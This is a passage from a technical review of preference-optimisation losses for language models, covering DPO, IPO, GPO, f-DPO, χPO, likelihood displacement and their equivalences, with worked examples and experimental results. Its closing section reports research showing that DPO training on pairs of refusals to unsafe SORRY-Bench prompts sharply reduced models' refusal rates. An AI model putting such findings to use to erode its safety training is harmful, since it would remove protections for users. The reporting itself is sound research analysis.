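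Tang and colleagues call this result "equivalence of optimal solutions", meaning that one-stage and two-stage training agree for any given curve. Different curves can still lead to different rewards and policies. In the earlier example in which 80% of raters prefer A to B, the logistic loss is lowest at βρ = 1.39, but the squared loss is lowest at 0.6.

We can also infer little from the theorem about policies that have not yet reached the minimum. In the RLHF objective, the KL penalty applies to responses the policy generates, whereas offline losses restrain the policy only on stored pairs, mainly by discouraging large values of ρ². Tang and colleagues show that the KL divergence has the same gradient as ½ρ² when the pairs come from the current policy, but not in general. In their toy example, ρ² on the stored data had several low points far from the reference policy, so reducing it need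 not reduce the KL divergence. When they trained summarisation models, the two quantities moved together at large β and much less closely at small β.

In the main experiment, the same model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, and all six curves reached similar peaks. Performance rose and then fell as each policy moved away from its starting point. A second experiment used human labels for training and Google's PaLM-2 to judge 2,000 summaries. The curves again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of curve. All six did best with β between 0.1 and 1, whereas most had peaked near 10 in the main experiment, so the best β depends on the setup even for a single curve.

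Later writers sometimes treat the two frameworks as one. Raheja and Pochhi present GPO's formula as ΨPO and describe KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO as special cases, but their theorem lists only DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF. The other four don't fit the formula, which requires both stored pairs and a reference policy.

### What later frameworks leave free

Two later frameworks have nearly identical names but change different things. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) introduced f-DPO, which replaces the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with another f-divergence. This family of measures compares two distributions by applying a convex function g to the ratio u = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). Solving the new objective for the reward gives β·g′(u) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the loss becomes

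−log σ(β·g′(u⁺) − β·g′(u⁻))

The usual penalty, reverse KL, has g(u) = u log u and gives DPO. Forward KL, which swaps the two distributions, has g(u) = −log u and g′(u) = −1/u. Cutting a response to a tenth of its reference probability corresponds to lowering its reward by 2.3β under reverse KL and by 9β under forward KL, so the policy retains more of the responses it could give before under forward KL. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same substitution, but its printed f-DPO loss omits β and −log σ and would train a different model.

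In the experiments in *Beyond Reverse KL*, reverse KL usually aligned the model best but made its responses less diverse. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), other researchers have used a chi-squared divergence to penalise over-optimisation more aggressively. Changing the divergence changes the training objective, and therefore which policy is optimal.

In *f-PO*, Han, Jiang and colleagues instead vary which divergence measures the distance between the policy being trained and the best policy. Their framework includes DPO and EXO, which uses reverse KL. Changing the divergence doesn't change the target policy, so a model that can represent the target exactly would reach it under any of the standard divergences. A more limited model can only approximate the target, and each divergence favours a different approximation.

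*Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) takes a more unusual approach and translates losses into logic. It treats the probability that a model gives a response as the probability that the response is valid. A loss then compares two statements, one favouring the chosen response and one favouring the rejected one, by applying −log σ to the log ratio of their probabilities.

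ORPO's preference term compares the statements "only the chosen response is valid" and "only the rejected response is valid". If the model gives the two responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the statements have probabilities 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and their ratio, 1.5, is ORPO's odds ratio. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which drops DPO's reference policy and adds an SFT term, compares "the chosen response is valid" with "the rejected response is valid", which gives a ratio of 1.2. Both losses encode the rule that if the rejected response is valid, the chosen one should be too. They differ in how they treat the case where both are valid, which ORPO leaves out and CPO counts on both sides of the ratio.

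This translation makes it possible to count losses. A loss that uses n probabilities has 2^n combinations of valid and invalid responses. Each combination can count towards the first statement, the second, both or neither, which gives 4^(2^n) possible losses. DPO uses four probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference policy, so the total is 4^16, or about 4.3 billion. Many of these are meaningless or duplicates. The count also excludes differences in the loss curve, β and length normalisation, so DPO and IPO have the same logical form.

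*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generalises both the loss and the model of human choice. It builds on proper losses, which are lowest on average when a forecast equals the true probability. DPO's KL penalty and its final −log σ both derive from one proper loss, the logarithmic loss. The framework allows a different proper loss for each, and it replaces Bradley–Terry with a wider class of models in which raters may also decline to choose.

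Their main theorem is that any valid combination of reward formula and loss is compatible with any choice model in this class. This weakens a common argument for new losses, because matching one of these models of human choice is no reason to prefer one valid loss over another.

Zhao and colleagues' RainbowPO framework is a list of seven components rather than a theorem. The components are length normalisation, the loss curve, a fixed margin γ, the reference policy, a weight for each example, a filter for selecting training responses, and an SFT term. The team added six of these to DPO one at a time, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and averaged four AlpacaEval 2 win rates from two AI judges.

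Length normalisation raised the average by 1.8 percentage points. The squared curve lowered it by 1.2 points, the fixed margin lowered it by 0.7, and the other three components changed it by less than 0.2. A single win rate had a standard error of roughly 0.8 to 1.5 points, so most of these effects could be noise. The response filter helped DPO slightly but lowered the average by 0.9 points when combined with length normalisation. Zhao and colleagues conclude that components that are separate in the formula are "not empirically independent".

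Finally, Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, replace DPO's reference policy with a free distribution ζ, which they call a prior:

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺) / ζ(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻) / ζ(y⁻)))

Setting ζ = π_ref gives DPO, and other choices give seven more methods, including SimPO.

| Framework | Left free | Held fixed | Methods it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΨPO (Azar and colleagues) | The function Ψ of the win rate | The KL penalty | RLHF and DPO under Bradley–Terry; IPO |
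| GPO (Tang and colleagues) | The loss curve | The margin ρ | DPO, IPO, SLiC without its SFT term |
| f-DPO (*Beyond Reverse KL*) | The divergence in the penalty | Bradley–Terry and the logistic curve | DPO |
| f-PO (Han and colleagues) | The distance from the trained policy to the best one | The best policy | DPO, EXO |
| Logic (Richardson and colleagues) | The two statements a loss compares | The loss curve, β and length normalisation, which it sets aside | DPO, CPO, ORPO, SimPO |
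| Proper losses (Zhou and colleagues) | Two proper losses and a choice model | The regularised reward objective | DPO, including variants with margins or length normalisation |
| RainbowPO (Zhao and colleagues) | Seven components | Training on pairs | Most pairwise variants |
| Mutual information (Tutunov and colleagues) | The prior ζ | The logistic curve | DPO, SimPO and six others |

### How a framework can include too much

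One way to test a framework is to look for losses it excludes. GPO requires the loss to depend on a pair only through ρ, which excludes KTO, ORPO and SimPO. Theorem 1 relies on this restriction.

The mutual-information framework has a much weaker restriction. To recover SimPO, Tutunov and colleagues choose

ζ(y) ∝ π(y|x)^(1 − 1/n) · exp(±γ / (2β))

where n is the length of the response, and the sign is plus for the chosen response and minus for the rejected one. Substituting this into their loss does produce SimPO's formula, but ζ is no longer a prior in any ordinary sense.

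ζ contains π, the policy under training, so it changes with the policy. The derivation finds the best policy while holding ζ fixed, which is therefore impossible. Repeating the maximisation with this ζ, treated as an unnormalised weight, adds a term β(1/n⁺ − 1/n⁻) inside σ. The term is small, 0.005β for responses of 100 and 200 tokens, but it means the derivation doesn't lead to SimPO.

This ζ also depends on which response the rater preferred. Tutunov and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that no response is chosen in one pair and rejected in another for the same prompt. The assumption is reasonable for mathematical answers that are either right or wrong, but it fails when two raters disagree about the same pair.

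The same trick works for any score S(y). Let ζ(y) = π(y|x) · exp(−S(y)/β). Then β log(π/ζ) equals S, and the framework's loss becomes −log σ(S(y⁺) − S(y⁻)). S could be the number of commas in a response, in which case the loss doesn't depend on the policy and so can't train it. S could also be −β·s(y), which trains the model to favour rejected responses. Both losses are special cases of the framework in the same sense that SimPO is. Recovering a method this way shows only that it applies the logistic curve to a difference between two scores, which a reader can already see from its formula.

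Mutual information, which here measures how much the response depends on the prompt, appears when training also optimises a ζ that is the same for every prompt. It plays no part in recovering the special cases, where Tutunov and colleagues fix ζ in advance and let it vary with the prompt. They also argue that optimising ζ along with the policy would reach a lower loss. They are right, because optimising over an extra variable never raises the minimum, but changing ζ can lower the loss without changing the policy. They report no experiments.

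The framework excludes some losses. IPO's squared curve doesn't fit, and Tutunov and colleagues say that CPO and ORPO would need extra constraints, which they hesitate to add without a principled reason. Other papers claim less when they recover an existing loss. *TGDPO* (2025) adds a weight for each token to DPO and recovers SimPO by making the weights depend on response length, but it presents this only as a sign that its framework is reasonable.

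*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) presents Opal, an algorithm that tries to rewrite a loss using one score per response, one weight per prompt and a monotone curve. If it succeeds, it returns a standard form for comparison with other losses. Otherwise it rejects the method and gives a reason, which for some methods is a concrete counterexample.

GRPO fails because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group. After this division, two responses with rewards of 1 and 0 are 2 apart if they are the whole group, but 0.31 apart if the group also contains rewards of 5 and −4. A single weight for the prompt can't produce both differences.

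Opal placed ten of 33 methods, including DPO, in one class and rejected eight. Three of the eight, including PPO, are outside its scope because they don't compare whole responses in pairs, so Opal provides evidence of a real difference for only five.

Opal's positive results show less than they seem to, because Gaikwad counts objectives as equivalent if they produce the same rankings and decisions. DPO's class includes cDPO, a variant that assumes some preference labels are wrong. If all raters agree on a pair and cDPO assumes a 10% error rate, its loss is lowest at βρ = log 9, about 2.2, while DPO's loss keeps falling as βρ grows. Opal also puts SimPO and ORPO in the same class, even though only ORPO has an SFT term, and it accepts IPO, whose loss is a parabola and so is not monotone.

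### What unification is good for

A good framework lets researchers apply existing theory to new losses. Tang and colleagues take a result called Bayes consistency from classification research. Suppose a share p of raters prefers A to B, z is the predicted lead of A, and f is the loss function. The average loss is p·f(z) + (1 − p)·f(−z), and its slope at z = 0 is (2p − 1)·f′(0). If most raters prefer A and f slopes downwards at zero, this slope is negative, so the average loss falls as z rises above zero. If f is also convex, the minimum must be at a positive z, where the model predicts that A is preferred.

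This guarantees the correct sign for a model that can score every pair independently. Preference training instead gives each response a single score, which can't represent cyclic preferences. Tang and colleagues only conjecture that some of the results carry over to this case.

Their framework assumes convex curves, but the Savage curve in their own table is concave when z is below −log 2, about −0.69. It still performed much like the others. Zhou and colleagues help explain how that is possible by proving that preference training doesn't need convexity as long as the underlying loss on probabilities is proper. The Savage loss is proper because it equals (1 − σ(z))², the squared error of a probability forecast.

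Theory can also predict the best β, but only roughly. Near the start of training, the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| converts a smooth curve's β into IPO's. The ratio is 1/2 for the logistic and Savage curves and 1 for the squared, truncated quadratic and exponential curves. In the main experiment of Tang and colleagues, the squared loss did best near β = 1, so the logistic and Savage losses should do best near 2 and the exponential loss near 1. The measured peaks for these three were closer to 10. The ratio therefore correctly predicts that the logistic and Savage losses do best at a higher β than the squared loss, but it misses the difference between the squared and exponential losses.

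The shape of the loss curve at large margins is a better guide. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses never stop pushing the margin up, so they need a larger β to keep the policy close to its reference. The hinge loss stops, but at large β its KL divergence was between those of the two groups. Researchers still need to search for the right β with either guide.

Rewriting losses in a common form can also expose a weakness. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) expresses DPO and SimPO as comparisons between the policy's preference for the chosen response and a threshold. SimPO's threshold is the constant γ. DPO's is β times the reference policy's preference, so the threshold is lower for pairs that the reference policy ranks badly.

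In the earlier example, the pair has a margin of 10, but the rejected response is still more likely than the chosen one. At β = 0.1, DPO's weight on that pair has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.27. Deng and colleagues use this analysis to design a loss whose threshold is large for badly ranked pairs and zero for correctly ranked ones.

Frameworks are also useful for finding untested losses. Zhao and colleagues interpret SimPO's γ as a reference policy that favours the chosen response by the same amount per token in every pair. Like the SimPO prior above, this imaginary policy is flawed because it depends on the labels. But it led to the idea of blending SimPO's implicit reference with the SFT model, which gives a range of losses from SimPO to length-normalised DPO.

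With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a blend raised the length-corrected win rate of length-normalised DPO from 44.3% to 47.5%. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, that rate rose only from 61.4% to 61.9%, and the uncorrected rate fell from 58.9% to 58.1%. The evidence for the blend depends heavily on one judge, but the experiment would have been hard to think of without the common formula.

Richardson and colleagues searched their space of losses more systematically by changing which combinations of valid and invalid responses count. They trained a 500-million-parameter Qwen model with each of four resulting losses and compared these models with one trained with CPO. One of the four won 52.0% of comparisons, and the other three won between 46.0% and 48.9%. Results varied widely by type of prompt. One of the four won 57.9% of comparisons on prompts from FLAN, a collection of instruction-following tasks,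 but only 34.7% on questions with false premises.

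## When does changing the loss change the best policy?

The equivalence theorems depend on assumptions about the raters, the responses they compared and the penalty for leaving the reference policy. When one of these assumptions fails, two losses can have different optima, or a single loss can have a different optimum for each dataset. More data of the same kind does not remove these differences.

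### Near-unanimous preferences

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each 50%. Let p be the share of raters who prefer A, and ρ the policy's margin in favour of A. DPO's average loss is lowest when σ(βρ) = p, so its best margin is log(p/(1 − p))/β. IPO's average loss is

p(ρ − 1/(2β))² + (1 − p)(ρ + 1/(2β))²

which is lowest at ρ = (2p − 1)/(2β). Because the reference policy is even, the probability of A is σ(ρ). The table gives this probability at each loss's optimum.

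| Raters who prefer A | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 57% | 53% | 51% |
| 99% | 99% | 62% | 61% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 62% | 100% | 51% |

At β = 1, DPO reproduces the raters' split, while IPO stays closer to the reference policy. Changing IPO's β can make the two agree for one split, but not for every split. With β lowered to about 0.22, IPO gives A 80% probability when 80% of raters prefer it, as DPO does. But when all raters prefer A, IPO with this β gives it only 91%, while DPO gives it 100%.

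The bottom row shows a larger problem. At β = 10, one extra percentage point of agreement raises DPO from 61% to 100%, while IPO, whose best margin is always finite, barely changes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, unanimous agreement implies an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs any finite penalty. Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic.

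### How a few labels imitate unanimity

The raters of a pair are unanimous much more often than the whole population is. If 80% of a population prefers A to B, three randomly chosen raters will all choose A 51% of the time, five will 33% of the time, and ten will 11% of the time. Anthropic's dialogues have only one rater per pair, so every pair looks unanimous.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three responses, A, B and C, and one preference label for each pair. A beat B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 training steps, the DPO policy put almost all its probability on A at every β they tried. The IPO policy stayed closer to the uniform reference policy when β was large.

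If a response never wins, DPO also drives its probability towards zero. Azar and colleagues expect this to be the more common failure, because many responses in a small dataset appear only once or twice. A language model is unlikely to reach either extreme on every pair, since all prompts share its weights and developers usually stop training early. But then the stopping point, rather than β, limits the policy.

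RLHF should have the same problem, because its reward model uses the same logistic loss. But Azar and colleagues' proof that the two methods share an optimum doesn't cover unanimous pairs, because it requires a finite reward function that minimises the loss, and no such function exists for those pairs.

In practice, developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits. Suppose its reward for A stops growing once it exceeds the alternative's by 3, which corresponds to a 95% preference. The best policy then gives A 95% at β = 1 and 57% at β = 10, so the KL penalty again limits how far the policy moves from the reference. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks this protection. The argument is plausible, but Azar and colleagues did not test it with an RLHF run.

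### Preferences that no single score can represent

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. If all three responses appear equally often in the comparisons, each wins half of its comparisons. The optimum of both DPO and IPO is then the reference policy, as it would be if the raters had no preferences.

Disagreement between groups can also violate Bradley–Terry, even if every rater is consistent. Suppose 50% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, 45% rank them B, C, A, and 5% rank them A, C, B. Then A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 95% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two rates imply that A would beat C about 96% of the time.

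With equal sampling, an even reference policy and β = 1, the optima are as follows.

| Response | Average share of votes against the other two | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 34% | 34% |
| B | 70% | 52% | 38% |
| C | 25% | 14% | 28% |

Both losses put B first, although a majority prefers A to B. This follows from the equations for the two optima in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. At IPO's optimum, s(y) rises with a response's win rate, which is its average share of votes against the sampled responses. At DPO's optimum, the fitted scores must reproduce every response's win rate, and a higher score always implies a higher fitted win rate. So with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, DPO and IPO rank the responses by s(y) in the same order, and only the gaps between the scores differ.

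Azar and colleagues report an example with four responses, A to D, that seems to contradict this. D wins 75% of comparisons against each of the others, while A wins 99% against B but only 25% against each of C and D. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured D and DPO favoured A. But if every pair is sampled equally often, D wins 75% of its comparisons overall and A about 50%, so DPO's optimum also favours D. Uneven sampling, a small sample or incomplete training could explain the reported result.

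It is debatable whether B is the wrong answer in the three-group example. Majority rule favours A, but 45% of raters rank A last, and 95% rank B first or second. Replacing DPO with IPO doesn't resolve this question, because both losses favour the response with the highest win rate.

### Which responses the raters compared

A win rate depends on the opponents. In the three-group example, B leads because it beats C so often. A would lead only if C made up less than a ninth of the sampled responses. In the 60% cycle, A comes first when B is sampled most often, because A beats B.

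*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that IPO has this problem under any fixed sampling distribution. For each distribution, there is a set of preferences under which one response beats all others by majority vote, but IPO ranks it below another response. Conversely, for any set of preferences with such a favourite, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank it first, for example one that samples the favourite almost all the time. Choosing such a distribution requires already knowing the favourite. Both results also apply to DPO, because it ranks responses in the same order as IPO.

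When Bradley–Terry holds exactly, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on the sampling distribution, provided every response has some chance of appearing. The paper proves that it does depend on it in every other case. IPO's optimum depends on the sampling distribution even when Bradley–Terry holds. For example, suppose 80% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 94% prefer A to C, which fits Bradley–Terry. At β = 1, DPO's margin between A and B is always 1.39. IPO's is 0.30 if C almost never appears, but 0.14 if nearly all sampled responses are C.

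Sampling cannot change IPO's order in this example. The same is true whenever preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if A is preferred to B and B to C, the preference for A over C is at least as strong as either of those. But sampling the top responses more often can widen the gaps and concentrate the policy on those responses. For DPO, the paper has only a weaker result, about weighted averages of the gaps after small changes in sampling.

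The drawback of IPO's protection against unanimity is therefore that two teams could use the same raters, the same β and unlimited data, and still reach different policies because different models wrote their responses. With DPO, this happens only to the extent that the raters' preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. The effect can compound when a model generates its own comparisons over several rounds of training.

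### A stronger penalty: χ²-preference optimization

The examples so far keep the KL penalty, but f-DPO replaces it with another divergence. The most fully analysed replacement is χ²-preference optimization (χPO). *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduced χPO to prevent over-optimisation, in which a policy's real quality declines while its score on the learned reward keeps improving. This happens because the learned reward is unreliable for responses that the reference policy rarely gives, and training favours those that the reward overestimates.

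If rewards span a range of R, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to exp(R/β), which is about 22,000 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. Under χPO's penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β, or 11 for the same values.

The penalty is the KL divergence plus the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (u − 1)² over responses from the reference policy, where u is again π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). The KL part has to stay, because a pure χ² penalty can push a response's probability to exactly zero, and DPO's step of solving for the reward then fails. In f-DPO's notation the penalty has g(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u, so g′(u) = u + log u. The loss becomes

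−log σ(βρ + β(u⁺ − u⁻))

This is DPO's loss with one added term. The full method also clips the quantity inside σ at plus or minus twice the largest possible reward.

Near the start of training, u is close to 1 + log u, so the added term is close to βρ and χPO behaves like DPO with β doubled. As u moves away from 1, this approximation fails because u is exponential in log u. No value of β makes the two losses match, so χPO is a different objective. In the two-response example with 80% agreement and β = 1, its optimum gives A a probability of 67%. If all raters agree, χPO without clipping still gives A a probability of 100% at every β, so it doesn't solve the unanimity problem that IPO addresses.

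An example from Huang and colleagues shows what χPO adds. A prompt has four responses, two of them rare, and the dataset contains ten pairs. There is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in any pair. If so, the learner cannot tell from the data which of the two is good and may guess wrong. The table shows the resulting policies at β = 0.1.

| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
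|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, acceptable | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% | 72% |
| Common, bad | 40% | 0 | 0 | under 0.1% | 2% |
| Rare, good | 5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Rare, bad | 5% | 0 | 1 | 94% | 26% |

The reference policy earns an average true reward of 0.30. DPO lowers this to 0.03, and χPO raises it to 0.36, although both use the same mistaken reward. A larger β would prevent DPO's drop here, since DPO earns about 0.33 at β = 0.5. Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate case in which no β works for DPO.

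### What χPO guarantees

The guarantee compares χPO with any other policy π*, and depends on how well the data cover that policy. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by C, the average of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over responses from π*. In the example, C is 2 for a policy that always gives the common acceptable response and 20 for one that always gives the rare good response. With n preference pairs and a suitable β, χPO's average reward falls short of that of π* by at most about

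K · √(C/n)

where K depends on the range of rewards and the size of the model class. Halving the bound takes four times as many pairs. The corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, even when π* itself is well covered.

The proof uses a property of the χ² divergence that the KL divergence lacks. The error of the learned reward on a policy's own responses is at most about its error on the dataset times √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the divergence of that policy from the reference policy. Penalising χ² therefore amounts to subtracting an allowance for possible error.

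The guarantee has five conditions:

- Bradley–Terry describes the raters.
- The reference policy generated both responses in every pair.
- The model can represent the best policy under the new penalty.
- The reward differences implied by the policies have a known bound.
- β suits the coverage of π*, which nobody knows in advance. A default β still works, but the bound then grows with C instead of √C.

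The first condition is essential, since Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer this type of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, however much data it has. K also contains the factor exp(2R), where R is the range of rewards. A single pair with 99% agreement implies a range of at least 4.6, so this factor is at least about 9,800. The guarantee is therefore weakest for near-unanimous preferences.

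### What tests of χPO found

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to compare the results with a baseline. The win rates are averages over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
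| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting for DPO, one pass with β = 0.05, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when training runs longer or β is smaller. χPO starts training with twice DPO's effective β, but this can't explain the advantage, because χPO at β = 0.005 starts out like DPO at 0.01 and still beat DPO at 0.05 by more than 13 points after four passes. The experiment supports the claim that χPO resists over-optimisation, but not the claim that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

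Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, tested χPO outside the conditions of its guarantee, using UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. χPO beat the starting model in 70.7% of comparisons for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 82.8% for Mistral-7B. Their own method, PEPO, which trains several DPO-like policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses to which they all assign high probability, reached 76.1% and 87.2%. Unlike χPO's guarantee, PEPO's doesn't require knowing where the responses came from, but the proof covers only finite sets of prompts and responses, with a separate probability for each response. The unmet condition may not explain χPO's lower scores, because combining several policies could help for other reasons.

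Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) got mixed results when they compared the χ² version with DPO in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*. They trained Pythia-2.8B with each method on Anthropic's dialogues and had GPT-4 compare each model's responses with the dataset's chosen ones. The χ² version won 53.5% of its comparisons and DPO won 48.5%, but the χ² version's responses were less diverse. On Reddit summaries with a larger model, GPT-J, the χ² version won 46.0% and DPO won 47.0%.

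The highest win rate on the dialogues, 57.0%, came from a loss with the same optimum as DPO. Kim and colleagues derived a family of such losses, which are all minimized by the same ratio between the two responses' probabilities but weight the pairs differently during training. All the win rates on dialogues are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 test prompts and a standard error of roughly 3.5 points, so the gap between 57.0% and 53.5% could be noise. Even so, a loss can score higher without changing the optimum, and changing the optimum doesn't guarantee a higher score.

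*SquareχPO* (2025) has since adapted χPO to labels that are corrupted or altered to protect raters' privacy. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) introduces SquaredPO, a loss with a different penalty, and reports that it resists over-optimisation better than DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Which assumptions real datasets violate

Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a single optimum assumes that the data cover every possible response. No real dataset does, because each prompt comes with only a handful of responses, often just two. If the data compare A with B and never include C, any policy with the right ratio of A's probability to B's minimises the loss, whether it gives C a probability of 1% or 99%.

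Many datasets also violate χPO's assumption that the reference policy wrote the responses. UltraFeedback does, and so do Anthropic's dialogues when they are used to train Pythia. Kim and colleagues followed the common practice of first fine-tuning Pythia on the chosen responses. This brings the reference policy closer to the data, but trains it to imitate only the chosen response in each pair. Barla and colleagues note that smaller models often learn from the responses of larger proprietary ones. Outsiders can't obtain those models' probabilities, so they can't correct for the mismatch.

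IPO's derivation also assumes that both responses in a pair are independent samples from the same distribution. A developer breaks this assumption by pairing the highest-rated response with a random or low-rated one.

Violations of Bradley–Terry are harder to measure. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* builds preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score responses on several attributes, and finds 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 that are strongly transitive. But for each pair of responses, the experiment picked one attribute at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference, so the cycles don't come from raters' choices. For example, A might beat B on one attribute, and B might beat C on another.

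Most preference datasets can't be used to test whether Bradley–Terry holds. With only two responses to a prompt, the model can fit any split of the votes. Testing it takes at least three responses to the same prompt, and enough raters per pair to estimate what percentage prefer each response.

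## What does the loss leave open about the trained model?

When a dataset compares only two responses to a prompt, a loss that depends only on the margin ρ determines how far apart those two should be. It does not determine the probability of either response, or the probabilities of the responses nobody rated.

### One equation for two probabilities

Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy assigns probability 0.20 to the chosen response and 0.10 to the rejected one. The table compares this starting point with two policies that training could produce.

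| | Chosen | Rejected | All unrated responses | Margin ρ | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Displaced policy | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 1.61 | 0.182 |
| Improved policy | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.61 | 0.182 |

The displaced policy gives the response that raters preferred half as often as the reference policy does. Its loss is still much lower than the reference policy's, because it gives the rejected response only a tenth as often. It has moved 0.19 of probability to responses nobody rated. The improved policy has exactly the same loss, although it gives the preferred response five times as often as the displaced policy. Real responses have far lower probabilities than these, so the shift matters mainly because the probabilities of similar responses shift too.

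*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han et al., 2025) describes the problem as one equation with two unknowns, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Any policy that makes the chosen response ten times as likely as the rejected one has a loss of 0.182 here. At that ratio, the two probabilities can rise only to about 0.91 and 0.09, where they add up to one, but they can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

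### Likelihood displacement

Several teams had noticed chosen responses becoming less likely during DPO training. In October 2024, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and gave the account that most later work builds on. Their analysis covers losses of the form

ℓ(log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻))

where ℓ is a convex, differentiable curve that slopes downwards at the start of training. The curve may differ from pair to pair, so it can include the reference policy's log probabilities, which are constants for a given pair. DPO, IPO and the GPO family all have this form. So does SLiC without its SFT term, apart from the corner in its curve.

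Displacement is benign if the probability lost by the chosen response goes to responses that are as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Razin and colleagues found both kinds in a simple experiment. They fine-tuned three models to answer whether they agreed with a statement, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt with two one-word answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

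| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", other spellings of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |

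The harmful cases are those where the two answers have similar meanings. To choose its next token, a language model represents the text so far as a vector, called the hidden embedding, and has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its vector with the hidden embedding, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. To favour "No" over "Never", a gradient step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with "No".

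A made-up example in two dimensions shows the effect. Suppose the vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (3, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes". Subtracting the "Never" vector from the "No" vector gives (−1, −1). A step of 0.1 times this difference changes the score of "No" by −0.2, of "Never" by −0.4 and of "Yes" by +0.2. If the model began with 80% for "No" and 10% for each of the others, it now gives "No" 77.6%, "Never" 7.9% and "Yes" 14.5%. The margin of "No" over "Never" has grown, as intended, but the model is now more likely than before to give the opposite answer, "Yes".

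Training also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes the probability of "No" back up, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Razin and colleagues proved that the preferred answer in such a one-word experiment can't lose probability if the hidden embedding stays fixed.

For longer responses, the analysis suggests that displacement depends on how similar the hidden embeddings of the two texts are. Razin and colleagues measured this with a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). It sums the hidden embeddings along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with each group covering a different range of scores. The log probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups.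 Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

### How training to refuse reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also showed that displacement can undo safety training. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and had each model write two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled the responses, and refusals counted as better than compliance. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. In those cases, a reward model picked the better refusal.

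DPO training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result. Training only on pairs of two refusals also lowered the rate, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

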